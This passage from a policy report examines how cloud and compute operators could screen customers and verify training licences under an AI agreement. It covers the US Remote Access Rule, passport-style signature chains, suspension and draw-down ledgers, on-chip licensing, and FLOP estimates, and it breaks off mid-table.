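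With few cases to screen, each mistake matters more. A bank that misses one sanctioned payment in a hundred may still hinder the sanctioned party, but an operator that misses one frontier-scale training run may have helped produce the kind of model the agreement was supposed to control.

Operators would also get little practice at spotting a false licence, and a licensing body couldn't learn much from a handful of real cases. The body could adapt the regulators' method of planting names by sending operators test orders with expired or forged licences. Smaller clouds and resellers would need particular attention if the Swedish finding about smaller banks also holds for them.

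Training takes longer than a payment, so an operator has more time than a bank to correct a screening mistake. A bank often can't recover the money once a payment has gone through, but an operator that discovers a forged licence one month into a three-month run can still prevent two-thirds of the computation. Continued checking is therefore more valuable for compute than for a single payment.

A treaty would also have to specify what the operator must do with the partly trained model after stopping a run. If the operator only ends the rental, which is like rejecting a payment, the developer might take its saved copy and finish the training elsewhere. The equivalent of blocking a payment would be to lock the copies on the operator's machines until the licensing body decides what to do with them. That would intrude much more on the developer's property, and it would achieve nothing if the developer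 already had a copy somewhere else.

OFAC's reporting deadline of ten business days would also be too long. In those two weeks, a cluster of 30,000 chips could perform about 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP at the rate assumed earlier, which by itself would exceed the level at which *A Narrow Path* requires a licence. A developer that one operator had turned away could therefore do substantial training at another before the licensing body heard of the refusal. Operators would need to report refusals within hours, or a day or two at most.

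### What would take the place of correspondent banking?

US sanctions have influence abroad partly because foreign banks usually need an account at a US bank, known as a correspondent account, to make payments in dollars. If the US government threatens to cut off that account, a foreign bank may comply with US sanctions even when its own government doesn't require it to. A licensing agreement would need a comparable way to influence operators in countries that hadn't joined.

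The nearest equivalent is probably the supply of advanced chips. Foreign data centers depend on a few suppliers, many of them subject to US export rules, and the US government can attach conditions to the sale. It has begun to do so for remote use with the Remote Access Rule, which covers certain foreign data-center activities, as the law firm Wiley Rein explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

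Chips give a government less continuous control than bank accounts do. A foreign bank needs its correspondent account every day and starts losing business as soon as the account closes. A data center that has its chips can keep using them for years. The threat to withhold new chips would mainly affect operators that want to expand or need to replace old equipment, and a developer that wanted only one forbidden training run might accept losing access to future chips. The renewable chip permissions that Aguirre proposes would make the dependence continuous if they were hard to defeat.

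Intermediaries weaken both kinds of control. A bank with a correspondent account at a US bank can use it to make payments for other banks, whose customers the US bank never deals with. Similarly, a reseller can rent a cluster for a developer the cloud provider doesn't know. Chips pose a further problem because someone can ship them to a forbidden buyer after a lawful sale. National Law Review mentions allegations that Megaspeed, a Singapore-based partner of Nvidia, diverted chips to China.

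## Which laws already make compute suppliers check their customers?

For most of the cloud industry's history, US export rules did not cover rented computing. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* recounts that BIS advised in January 2009, and again in 2014, that providing computing capacity over the internet was outside its rules. The chips stayed in place, and the customer received only the results of its calculations. Chinese companies could therefore rent the chips they couldn't buy, and this loophole prompted Egan and Heim's scheme. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that as export controls on China tightened, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand began to appear among the ten largest importers of advanced US AI chips. It attributes this partly to data centers built to serve customers in China.

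The federal government and California made several attempts to have suppliers find out who was using their machines. Most of them came to nothing.

### Attempts before the Remote Access Rule

The US Commerce Department proposed a rule in January 2024 that would have required US cloud providers, and foreign resellers of their services, to identify their foreign customers and those customers' beneficial owners. If a provider knew that a foreign customer's order could be used to train a large AI model suited to cyberattacks, it would have had to report the order to the department, normally within 15 days. The rule would not have required the provider to refuse the customer, but the department could have restricted particular customers itself.

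The training reports depended on the executive order of October 2023, and the department had not issued a final rule when President Trump revoked that order. The revocation also ended a requirement for owners of very large clusters to tell the government each cluster's location and computing power.

California's SB 1047, which the legislature passed in August 2024 but which never became law, is known mainly for the safety duties it would have put on developers. It would also have put duties on companies that run computing clusters when a customer used enough compute to train a model covered by the bill, meaning one that took more than 10^26 FLOP and cost over $100 million. The operator would have had to record who the customer was, how it was paying and what it wanted the cluster for. It would also have had to assess whether the customer intended to train such a model, repeat the assessment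 if the customer came back, and be able to promptly shut down everything the customer was running.

These clauses came closer to a licence check than anything now in US law, because they would have required the operator to ask about the training run itself. But the bill defined a cluster as machines capable of at least 10^20 operations a second, about 100,000 H100s at the 16-bit precision common in training. A cluster of 30,000 H100s would have fallen below that threshold, even though it could have trained a covered model in about three months. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, objecting that it focused on the largest models whether or not anyone used them in risky settings. SB 53, the narrower law he signed a year later, imposes duties on developers but not on cluster operators.

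In autumn 2024 BIS gave foreign data centers an incentive to check their customers. Under its voluntary Data Center Validated End-User programme, a data center could apply for standing approval, which let suppliers ship it advanced chips without a separate licence for each sale. In return, the data center had to tell BIS about its customers and security, and accept inspections. The Remote Access Rule has since removed this authorisation, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

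The Biden administration's most ambitious attempt was the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025. It would have extended licensing for advanced chips to the whole world, with exceptions for close allies and for orders of up to about 1,700 chips per customer per year. It would also have required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, which would have limited what a cloud provider could train for a Chinese customer. This requirement was the only one of the export measures triggered by the compute used to train a model, but it would have applied when the weights left the country, after training was over.

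BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, but it did not formally repeal the rule until it issued the Remote Access Rule (*Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, 2026).

The Remote Access Security Act would let BIS require licences for remote access to controlled goods, as it already does for exports. The House of Representatives passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026), but it has not become law. It will lapse unless the Senate acts before this Congress ends in early January 2027.

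One smaller measure did take effect. In January 2026, BIS set conditions for selling certain advanced chips to China. One condition listed in the Federal Register is that the recipient must use "rigorous" customer checks to keep unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely. The seller therefore needs assurance that a Chinese data center checks its own customers.

### What the Remote Access Rule requires

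The Remote Access Rule makes customer checks a concern for anyone who sells or runs advanced US chips abroad. BIS (2026) says the rule was written "by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. The Treasury also houses OFAC, and the rule's duties resemble those of banks in several respects.

Its central provision requires a licence to supply advanced AI chips, or servers containing them, to certain data centers outside the United States. The supplier needs one if it knows that the data center gives, or will give, companies from restricted countries access to more than 12 million aggregate TPP. The restricted countries are China, Russia, Iran and others under a US arms embargo (Country Group D:5 in the regulations), plus Macau. A company counts as being from a restricted country if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in one, so a Chinese group's Irish subsidiary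 counts. BIS decides on applications case by case.

Total processing performance (TPP) measures a chip's maximum speed. It equals the number of operations the chip can perform each second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. An H100 can perform about 989.5 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 989.5 × 16, or 15,832. Aggregate TPP is the sum for all the chips in a group. National Law Review calculated how many chips it takes to pass the trigger.

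| Chip | TPP per chip | Chips needed to exceed 12,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |

The trigger of 758 H100s is less than half of what the AI Diffusion Rule would have let a customer import each year without a licence. An order for 30,000 H100s would be almost 40 times the trigger. But the trigger doesn't depend on how long a customer keeps the chips, and 758 H100s would need about ten years to perform 10^26 FLOP at the rate assumed earlier.

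Chips at different sites count together toward the trigger if the sites are "linked data centers", which share work and data over a network as if they were one facility. A Chinese company that rented 400 H100s at each of two linked sites would have access to 12.7 million TPP, enough to require a licence. The rule is less clear about two unrelated Chinese companies that rent 400 each. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) notes that the rule doesn't settle whether an operator must add together the access of separate restricted customers.

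### Checking the customer's customer

The rule requires chip suppliers to consider whom a data center's customers serve, as well as who owns them. BIS explains in the preamble that the trigger also covers a customer from an unrestricted country that trains models for a restricted company, takes part in training them, or provides models to it. Suppose a Singaporean firm rents 1,000 H100s to train a model for a Chinese client. The data center's only contract is with the Singaporean firm, but anyone supplying the data center with those chips needs a licence if they know about the client.

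Providing models is a much wider category than training them. A developer may offer a finished model to thousands of businesses, and the data center usually has no reason to know who those businesses are. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer expects that data centers may have to amend their contracts with customers to get this information, and that those customers may have to do the same with theirs.

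"Knowledge" in export law includes awareness of a high probability, so a supplier can break the rules without being certain that a forbidden use will occur. It also cannot protect itself by not asking. Anyone selling chips to a foreign data center must obtain information about how that data center checks its customers, including whether persons in restricted countries directly or indirectly own or control those customers. If the data center cannot or will not answer, BIS will presume that the supplier knew of a forbidden use, unless the supplier resolves the doubt before going ahead.

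In practice, the chip seller inspects the data center's customer checks, and a data center with poor records may be unable to buy chips. Testing for control as well as ownership raises the same difficulty that banks face with sham transfers. According to National Law Review, BIS included the control test to stop companies from avoiding the rule through spin-offs and restructurings.

### Chips already in place

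The duties continue after the sale. If a data center takes on new customers and its supply to restricted companies passes the trigger, BIS treats the change of use as a transfer of the chips, which needs a licence even though no chip has moved. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that the duty falls on whoever possesses or is responsible for the hardware, including an operator that had no part in importing it. A company that takes over another's cluster therefore can't rely on the original buyer's paperwork.

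Suppliers that ship chips without a licence must warn the recipient that a later change of use may need one, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). BIS can also notify a company that it needs a licence to supply specified goods to a particular person or destination. Operators under a licensing agreement would need a similar way to receive official intelligence and act on it.

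Some data centers were already supplying a "significant" volume of compute to restricted companies when the rule appeared. They have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence if they want to continue, and otherwise "face future export restrictions". Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer points out that they must have obtained the licence by then, so an application still pending at BIS would not be enough. The provision doesn't define "significant", but WilmerHale thinks BIS probably means the 12,000,000 trigger.

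There is an exception for commercial recommender systems, the software that online shops and social media companies use to choose which products or posts to show each user. The supplier must report the arrangement to BIS, and the data center must provide the compute only for that purpose. The exception does not cover systems that generate new text, images or software. According to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the rule exempts operators that serve recommender systems, but its preamble requires them to get a licence after 90 days.

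Only this exception depends on what the customer is computing, and it will be hard to police. A customer could use the chips to recommend products during the day and to train a chatbot at night. The operator might notice a change in network traffic, but without access to the code it would mostly have to rely on what the customer said.

The law firm Katten advises data centers to add up the compute allocated to each group of related customers across linked sites. It also recommends contracts that forbid resale to restricted companies and let the operator audit customers and suspend or terminate their service. An operator that took these steps would have much of what it needed to enforce a training licence, including a running count of each customer's chips and a contractual right to cut off that customer's access.

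The rule also requires a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil for any use, because BIS considers diversion likely there. Recipients with US headquarters or a US parent are exempt if the supplier files monthly reports. The new customer rule doesn't cover data centers inside the United States, because nobody has exported their chips. A Chinese company could rent 30,000 H100s in Texas without triggering the rule, though sanctions or other controls might still stop the deal.

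### Does BIS have the power to do this?

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives BIS authority over the export, reexport and in-country transfer of goods, software and technology, but doesn't mention remote access. BIS used to treat computing services as outside its rules because the provider "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user". WilmerHale finds it notable that BIS has now acted without a change in the statute, even though it had supported the Remote Access Security Act, apparently believing that it needed such a change.

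BIS can reasonably answer that the new rule formally regulates the chips, not the rental, and that export controls have long depended on what the recipient will do with the goods. It calls the rule "a logical extension of existing controls". That argument seems strong when a supplier is about to ship new chips to a data center that it knows will serve Chinese companies. It is weaker when the chips are already abroad and the operator signs another customer, because the only "transfer" is then a change in who uses them.

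The 90-day requirement seems to have the weakest legal basis, since it applies to data centers that may have changed nothing. WilmerHale notes that BIS doesn't identify which existing prohibition the required licence would lift. This may be why the stated consequence of noncompliance is a restriction on future exports.

BIS also maintains that some of the rentals were unlawful long before November 2026. Since October 2023, its rules have required a licence to export advanced chips "for an entity" with its headquarters or ultimate parent in a restricted country. BIS now says this phrase always covered restricted companies that bought the chips indirectly or remotely used more than half of a data center's total compute, as well as those that received the chips. Holland & Knight quote BIS's advice that companies should disclose violations voluntarily.

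The older provision depends on a customer's share of the data center's compute, while the new one depends on the amount of compute the customer can access. If a data center rents 400 of its 600 H100s to a Chinese company, the company has access to 6.3 million TPP, well below the new trigger. But it uses two-thirds of the compute, so on BIS's reading the older provision would apply. If a data center rents 5,000 of its 20,000 H100s to the same company, the new trigger applies, but the company's share is only a quarter.

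Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls BIS's assertions about past deployments "contestable", and National Law Review describes the prohibition as retroactive. BIS's earlier advice gives the critics a good case but doesn't quite settle the matter, because it addressed whether a computing service is itself an export, while BIS's current argument is about the purpose of exporting the chips. A company that read the advice in 2024 could easily have concluded that renting to Chinese customers was lawful. It must now decide whether to report itself, and Katten recommends consulting a lawyer first.

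Governments could avoid much of the argument over regulators' authority under an international agreement if their national laws expressly covered remote access. Operators will find it harder to refuse a valuable customer who can plausibly reply that the regulator had no authority to demand the refusal.

### Europe, China and the bills before Congress

The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on companies that develop models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, including a duty to notify the European Commission when a model reaches that level. The Act does not require the cloud provider that supplied the chips to check that the developer has notified the Commission, or to stop the training run if it hasn't.

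China's 2023 measures on generative AI apply to companies that offer such services to the public, and require some of them to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. Chinese cybersecurity law also requires many network services to register users under their real names. A Chinese cloud provider may therefore know a good deal about who its customers are, but these laws don't require it to ask whether a customer has permission to train a large model.

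US Representatives Josh Gottheimer and John Moolenaar introduced the Cloud Security Act in June 2026. According to IANS's *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026), it would allow but not require cloud providers to report suspected misuse by foreign adversaries to the Commerce Department. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a Senate bill of September 2025, would make developers submit their most advanced systems for government evaluation, but it is not aimed at the companies that rent them chips.

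Stricter rules on chips may come sooner. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a bipartisan push to add tighter export controls to the year-end defence bill. But the push grew out of anger over chip sales to China, so any new duties would probably also concern who gets the chips.

### Who the customer is and what it trains

Suppose a French developer with no restricted owners or clients orders the 30,000 chips from a data center in Norway. Under the Remote Access Rule, the data center should find out who owns the developer and who its clients are. If the answers are satisfactory, the developer can start training at once, however large the run and whatever the model might be able to do. But a Chinese company that wants 800 H100s to forecast the weather needs someone to obtain a licence for it, even though that many chips could not come near 10^26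 FLOP in any reasonable time.

The rule treats these two customers differently because it is meant to keep computing power from particular countries. A licensing agreement would instead be meant to control particular training runs, including those of American and European companies, and China would presumably have to be a member.

Under the Remote Access Rule, the supplier or the data center applies for a licence to provide chips or compute to a type of customer, whereas a training licence would belong to the developer and cover one training run. No current law creates a document like that for compute operators to ask for, or an official register where they could look it up.

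## How would an operator confirm that a licence is genuine, current and covers this run?

None of the proposals described earlier specifies a training licence or its register in detail. The licence format, shared ledger and outage rules below are therefore a synthesis that borrows from systems governments already use to check passports, chemical exports and trade in endangered species. The figures in the examples are illustrative.

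### What the licence has to contain

An operator can check an order only against what the licence states. A usable licence for the 30,000-chip order would need at least these entries.

| Entry | Example | What the operator compares it with |
|---|---|---|
| Licensee | The developer's registered name and company number, and its public key (explained below) | The customer's identity documents and its answer to a test message |
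| Run identifier | A unique number for one training run | The order and the entry in the register |
| Compute ceiling | 10^26 FLOP in total | The operator's own meter and the balance in the ledger |
| Sites | One cluster in Norway and one in Canada | The location of the chips on order |
| Dates | 1 March to 31 August 2027 | The rental period |
| Conditions | A safety test halfway through the run | A confirmation from the licensing body, because the operator can't judge the test |
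| Issuer | A national regulator, with its digital signature | The list of recognised issuers |

The licence must specify whether its compute ceiling includes experiments before the final run, which use a lot of compute, and work lost to hardware faults. The simplest rule for an operator would be to count everything the customer's chips do under that licence, since the operator can't easily tell a wasted calculation from a useful one. The developer would then need to ask for a higher ceiling.

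### Proving who issued it

A digital signature depends on a pair of very large numbers called keys. The issuer keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key. To sign a licence, the issuer's software condenses the text into a short fingerprint and uses the private key to compute a signature from it. The operator's software then uses the public key to test whether the signature matches the text. If somebody has changed the ceiling from 10^26 to 10^27 FLOP, the fingerprint will be different and the test will fail. Nobody can feasibly work out the private key from the public one, so a forger can't sign the altered text.

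Checking the signature stops an ordinary forgery if the operator has the right public key. Otherwise a forger could create a new key pair, sign a false licence and send the operator the matching public key.

Border officers face the same problem with electronic passports. The passport's chip carries a signature from the issuing state, and officers elsewhere need that state's public key to check it. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, runs a shared directory for this purpose. According to ICAO's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the border computer first checks the passport against a certificate, a signed file that identifies the owner of a public key. It then checks that certificate against the issuing state's root certificate, on which all the others depend.

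States therefore deliver a root certificate by secure diplomatic means and deposit it with ICAO in a formal ceremony. A state may email the file if the recipient verifies it separately, for instance against a printed fingerprint sent by diplomatic mail.

A licensing agreement could use a similar chain, with the international body's key at the root. Operators would install that key once, after confirming it through their own government. The body would sign the public key of each national regulator it allowed to issue licences, and could withdraw its approval if a regulator broke the rules. ICAO has no such power over passports, since every state may issue its own.

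ICAO also publishes a signed list of root certificates it trusts. The 24 September 2026 version contained 597 (ICAO, 2026). But according to the FAQ, anyone relying on such lists alone may have to wait for new certificates and must find each state's list of cancelled certificates elsewhere.

Even the directory used to verify passports does not include every country. ICAO (2026) announced a new version in March, and Gulf News' *Airlines and airports can verify documents remotely before passengers arrive* (2026) reported that it included 107 of the agency's 193 member states. ICAO planned to extend access to airlines and other private firms from September. Compute operators are also mostly private firms, and they would need access to a licence directory from the first day of a licensing regime.

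### When the issuer is the problem

If a corrupt official has access to the signing key, the resulting licence will pass every mathematical test, so an operator can't detect the fraud by checking the signature. A similar abuse allegedly occurred under the Convention on International Trade in Endangered Species (CITES), which requires permits from national authorities for much of the wildlife trade. Fox News' *Guinea arrests ex-wildlife director for alleged trafficking of chimps, endangered wildlife* reports that Guinea's former CITES representative was carrying blank official export permits when police arrested him. He had allegedly issued fraudulent permits for years.

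One remedy is to give other governments a chance to object before a licence takes effect. Governments already do this for chemicals that criminals use to make drugs. Under the 1988 UN convention against drug trafficking, an importing country can require notice of each shipment before it leaves. Governments exchange these notices through PEN Online, a system run by the International Narcotics Control Board. In Australia, an exporter must hold a licence and wait at least five business days after giving notice before shipping, according to the Office of Drug Control.

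INCB counted about 34,400 notices in the year to November 2024. Importing governments objected to 8% of them, usually for administrative reasons, and later released most of those shipments. In 2025 the system covered over 34,000 planned shipments, according to UN News (2026). United Nations in Ukraine reports that in March 2025 the system helped prevent the diversion of three tons of a fentanyl precursor that had come under international control only three months earlier.

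Its main weakness is that a government may never read the notice. INCB's *Precursor and chemical trends in illicit drug manufacturing* (2025) reports about 500,000 notices since 2006, of which authorities had viewed 85%, leaving roughly 75,000 unread. There would be perhaps a few dozen training licences a year, so a treaty could reasonably require each reviewing government to answer, and treat silence as a reason to wait.

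### Finding out about a suspension

A licence's digital signature still verifies after the licensing body suspends the licence. Passport systems handle a related problem with revocation lists, which border computers download and search for cancelled certificates. These lists cover the certificates used to sign passports, not individual passports, and each certificate may have signed a great many. A licensing body would also need to suspend one developer's licence without affecting others issued by the same regulator.

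Without a shared record of cancellations, an authority can issue documents and later claim that they were invalid. In 2022 and 2023, Guinea issued over 350 CITES certificates for more than 20,000 cubic metres of timber, from a stockpile that its own commission estimated at 14,000 cubic metres. Guinea claimed that many of the certificates were invalid, and according to CITES, its secretariat had to ask which ones.

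Electronic permits would help, but the CITES decision *Electronic systems and information technology* (2025) only invites member states to use them. A second decision of the same date asks a committee to continue developing standards for exchanging permit data. Many states still use a permit system from the 1970s, according to allAfrica. An AI licensing agreement would have far fewer documents and could require them to be electronic from the start.

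An operator could query the register directly. It would send the licence number and receive a signed reply with the time and the licence's current status, so it would learn of a suspension at its next query. But every check would depend on a working connection, and the register's staff would learn a good deal about when and where developers rent chips.

Alternatively, the licensing body could issue short-lived licences and renew them throughout the run. It would suspend a developer by declining the next renewal. The operator would need only an accurate clock and the licensing body's public key to check the current licence, but it could keep supplying a suspended developer until that licence expired.

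At the rate assumed earlier, 30,000 chips perform about 7 × 10^24 FLOP in a week. A licence renewed weekly could therefore let a suspended developer use another 7% of a 10^26 FLOP ceiling. Daily renewal would cut this to about 1%, and hourly renewal to less than 0.05%. But with hourly renewal, a short fault at the licensing body could interrupt every licensed run in the world.

Daily renewal with a live query before the run begins seems sensible. The licensing body could also send a signed suspension notice to each operator with chips reserved under the licence. The developer's right to contest the suspension is separate from how fast the operator hears about it.

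### A real licence, but for someone else

A signed licence is a computer file, so anyone with a copy can present it. If the licence includes the developer's public key, the operator can check that the presenter is the developer, much as a border officer or camera compares a traveller's face with the image in the passport chip. The operator sends a random number, the developer signs it with its private key, and the operator verifies the signature with the public key in the licence. An impostor with only a copy of the licence couldn't produce the signature, and replaying an old one would fail because the number changes each time.

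A licensed company could still answer the test on behalf of an unlicensed one. It might sign the rental contract, then let another developer's engineers use the chips. To catch this, the operator has to compare the licence with what else it knows about the customer, including who owns it, who pays and who can access the cluster. The licence could also forbid transfer, so that a licensee acting as a front would lose its permission.

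### A real licence, but for another run

Suppose a developer is licensed to train a model that helps design materials, but instead trains a general-purpose model of the same size. The dates, sites, chips and total compute could all match the licence. An operator that can't see the code has no obvious way to tell the two runs apart.

A correct notice gives little evidence of what happens to a shipment afterwards. For example, France used PEN Online to give notice of a shipment to Libya of 500 kilograms of ephedrine and 500 kilograms of pseudoephedrine, both of which can be used to make methamphetamine. INCB believes the shipment was diverted within the European Union.

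The licensing body could ask the developer to deposit a fingerprint of its training code and data before the run. Software on the chips would then have to confirm that the same code was running, without showing it to the operator. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) surveys the secure processing environments that might do this. Nvidia's H100 has one, but Ansari reports that these environments don't yet support work spread across several chips, and frontier training uses thousands. Developers also fix and adjust their code during training, so each change would need a new fingerprint.

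Inspectors could instead check the run afterwards. The developer would save snapshots of the model during training and record which data it used between them. An inspector would then repeat selected portions of the training and check whether the results matched those recorded. Ansari classes this method as needing more research, and it would require access that an ordinary cloud provider doesn't have.

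Until such methods work, the most useful safeguard may be to limit each licence to one run and a fixed amount of compute. A developer could still use its allowance on an undeclared model, but it would then have less left for the one it declared.

### One licence at two operators

A licence's compute ceiling offers little protection if a developer can present the same licence to several operators. If the ceiling is 10^26 FLOP, two operators could each verify the signature, identify the customer correctly and keep its use below the ceiling, while the developer used almost 2 × 10^26 FLOP in total.

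Arms traffickers have exploited the same gap in end-user certificates, in which an importing government declares who will receive the weapons. A trafficker with a genuine certificate for one delivery may try to use it for another. An exporter that checks only the certificate cannot know about the earlier delivery.

The remedy is for all operators to draw on one balance. Before releasing chips, an operator would reserve part of the allowance in a shared ledger, much as a hotel places a hold on a guest's credit card. Suppose the developer rents 20,000 chips from operator A in Norway and 20,000 from operator B in Canada, starting on the same day. At 400 trillion operations a second per chip, each cluster performs about 0.7 × 10^24 FLOP a day. The ledger below is in units of 10^24 FLOP, so the licence's balance starts at 100.

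| Event | Allowance assigned to A | Allowance assigned to B | Balance available |
|---|---|---|---|
| The licensing body opens the account | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| A reserves 60 | 60 | 0 | 40 |
| B requests 50, but can reserve only 40 | 60 | 40 | 0 |
| On day 50 A's cluster fails after using about 35, and A releases the other 25 | 35 | 40 | 25 |
| B reserves the 25 | 35 | 65 | 0 |
| On about day 94 B has used its 65 and stops the run | 35 | 65 | 0 |

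The ledger must process requests one at a time so that A and B can't both reserve the same units. They should also reserve units before using them, because if they only reported their use once a week, the two clusters could exceed the ceiling by nearly 10^25 FLOP before anyone noticed. The entries are only as reliable as the operators' meters, and the operators would have to agree on how to count FLOP.

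INCB has something like a draw-down ledger, but much weaker. Governments estimate how much of certain chemicals their countries legitimately need each year, and INCB compares planned shipments with those estimates. When shipments to several countries approached or exceeded the annual figure, INCB asked the authorities for an explanation. The estimates aren't a hard limit. Some countries gave estimates far above their actual imports, and more than 45 countries and territories had estimates over ten years old. Developers would have a similar incentive to request more compute than they needed, so the licensing body should examine the requested ceiling and cancel any unused allowance when a run ends.

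The ledger would also miss compute that nobody assigned to a licence. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest "compute accounting" for whole data centers. An operator would record what its chips did, let inspectors test the record, and show that the unexplained chip-hours were too few for a forbidden run. Inspectors might repeat some of the recorded work in a facility that all sides trust, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order". The licence ledger is much easier to build because it only has to cover the compute that operators assign to declared runs.

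### If the register is offline

An operator that can't reach the licence register has to decide whether to wait or go ahead with the run. A shipping company faced a similar choice over timber from Guinea, and stopped accepting cargo after it did not receive CITES documents for the whole volume. According to CITES, 510 containers holding 8,500 cubic metres had by then gone to China without authorisation.

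The operator should wait to start a new training run until it has confirmed the licence, since a delay of a day or two would rarely matter. But abruptly stopping a run already in progress wastes expensive computing time, and the developer may suffer for a fault at the licensing body.

An operator could let an existing run continue for up to 72 hours after its last daily renewal expired, but only within the allowance the operator had already reserved. An outage then couldn't push the run over its ceiling, because no other operator could have reserved the same units. The remaining danger is that the licence has been suspended and the operator hasn't heard. In that case, 30,000 chips could perform about 3 × 10^24 FLOP in the 72 hours, or 3% of the ceiling.

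A developer expecting a suspension might try to knock the register offline to gain those three days. The rules should therefore cap each licence's total grace period, so that repeated outages don't keep extending it. The licensing body could also run copies of the register in several countries. It could send suspension notices by ordinary email if necessary, because the signature would prove where they came from.

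### Chips that need a renewed code

The licensing body could bypass the operator by having the chips check for permission. In one design Ansari describes, engineers would build thousands of small security blocks into each chip, each controlling a piece of circuitry the chip needs to function.

Each block on the chip holds an allowance that falls as the chip works. To replenish it, the block generates a random number and the licensing body returns a signed code for that number. The block checks the signature using a public key that the manufacturer fixed in the hardware. If the allowance reaches zero, the block shuts off its circuitry and the chip stops working properly. Each block would need fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would take up less than 1% of an H100.

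The offline licensing described by Al Ramiah and colleagues works on the same principle. In a version from the research organisation RAND, a chip whose code had expired would run at 1% of its normal performance instead of being disabled. Intel already sells processors with features that customers pay to unlock, so the basic commercial mechanism works, but that doesn't show it would withstand a government with physical access to the chips.

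Ansari rates hardware off-switches as needing research and development, a category for ideas that are technically plausible but have no working prototype. He cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop reliable on-chip metering, and that enough of the new chips would take another four years to enter use, for a total of five and a half to eight years. The one-year estimate for offline licensing mentioned earlier was for a less secure software update.

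Chip codes could work with the shared ledger. When operator A reserved 60 units, the licensing body would issue codes worth 60 units to A's chips, and a dishonest operator couldn't exceed that limit without defeating the hardware. But a simple allowance limits only the amount of computation, so the developer could still train a model the licence doesn't cover. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) lists chips that run only approved models among 28 possible ways to verify a treaty, but cautions that some aren't ready to use.

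Governments may object more strongly than engineers, because whoever issues the codes could disable another country's data centers, including chips used for weather forecasting or by hospitals. Ansari expects many states to find that unacceptable. Some proposals would require several governments to approve each code, but Ansari found no detailed design for sharing that power.

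## How would an operator know that a customer is doing a frontier-scale training run?

To tell if a customer needs a licence, an operator has to estimate how many operations the customer's chips can perform and find out whether the customer is using them to train a model. The estimate takes only multiplication, but recognising training is much harder.

### Counting the operations

The total depends on four numbers:

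total FLOP = number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × seconds

Peak speed is the most FLOP a chip can perform in a second. Utilisation is the share of that speed a job achieves, which is well below 100% because chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or other chips.

At 40% utilisation, an H100 sustains about 396 trillion of its peak 989.5 trillion operations a second, close to the 400 trillion assumed so far. One chip therefore performs about 3.08 × 10^21 FLOP in 90 days (7,776,000 seconds), so a 10^26 FLOP training run of that length would need about 32,500 chips.

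Utilisation is the number an operator is least likely to know in advance. To reach 10^26 FLOP in 90 days, a developer would need about 26,000 H100s at 50% utilisation and about 43,000 at 30%. An operator deciding which customers to ask for a licence should therefore assume high utilisation. Heim and colleagues estimate that such a run needs around 60,000 H100s at 34% utilisation, but the formula gives about 38,000 with the peak speed used here. If an operator asked for licences only from customers with at least 60,000 chips, a customer with 50,000 could pass 10^26 FLOP without being asked for one.

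Billing records show the number of chips and the hours, and so the most computation a customer could have done. To find out how much the customer actually did, the operator has to measure the chips' activity. Ansari reports that the H100 already has internal counters for the operations it performs, but Nvidia designed them for finding faults, and he considers them a weak safeguard against anyone determined to falsify the count.

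### What is the export-control trigger in FLOP?

The Remote Access Rule's trigger is 12,000,000 aggregate TPP, which about 758 H100s reach. TPP is a chip's processing speed multiplied by the bit length of its operations. At 40% utilisation, 758 H100s would perform 3 × 10^17 FLOP a second, compared with 1.3 × 10^19 for the cluster of 32,500 H100s.

| Cluster | Aggregate TPP | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 10^25 FLOP | Time to 10^26 FLOP |
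|---|---|---|---|---|
| 758 H100s | 12 million | 39 days | 13 months | 10.6 years |
| 32,500 H100s | 515 million | 22 hours | 9 days | 90 days |

TPP measures speed and a training threshold measures an amount of computation, so converting one into the other requires assumptions about training time and bit length. An H100 handles 8-bit numbers about twice as fast as 16-bit ones, but its TPP is the same for both because TPP multiplies speed by bit length. A developer that could train entirely with 8-bit numbers would need only about five years on the 758 chips.

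If governments reused the 12,000,000 figure as the trigger for a training licence, operators would have to demand licences from customers with about a fortieth of the chips needed for a 90-day run of 10^26 FLOP. Most of those customers would not be doing frontier-scale training. The figure would work better for ruling customers out, because a customer below it could not reach 10^26 FLOP in any ordinary rental and the operator would not need to investigate them.

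The filter would still work for a threshold of 10^25 FLOP, where *A Narrow Path* begins to require licences, unless customers kept their chips for more than a year. It would be useless for enforcing the ban on training runs above 10^24 FLOP that Scher and colleagues propose, because a customer just below the trigger could break the ban in about six weeks.

### What an operator can see

An operator can't use the formula to distinguish a developer training a new model from one running a popular chatbot on the same number of chips, so it needs other signals. Heim and colleagues sorted the available data by how much of it operators already collect and how easily a customer could disguise it.

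| Information | Do operators collect it now? | Could a customer disguise it? |
|---|---|---|
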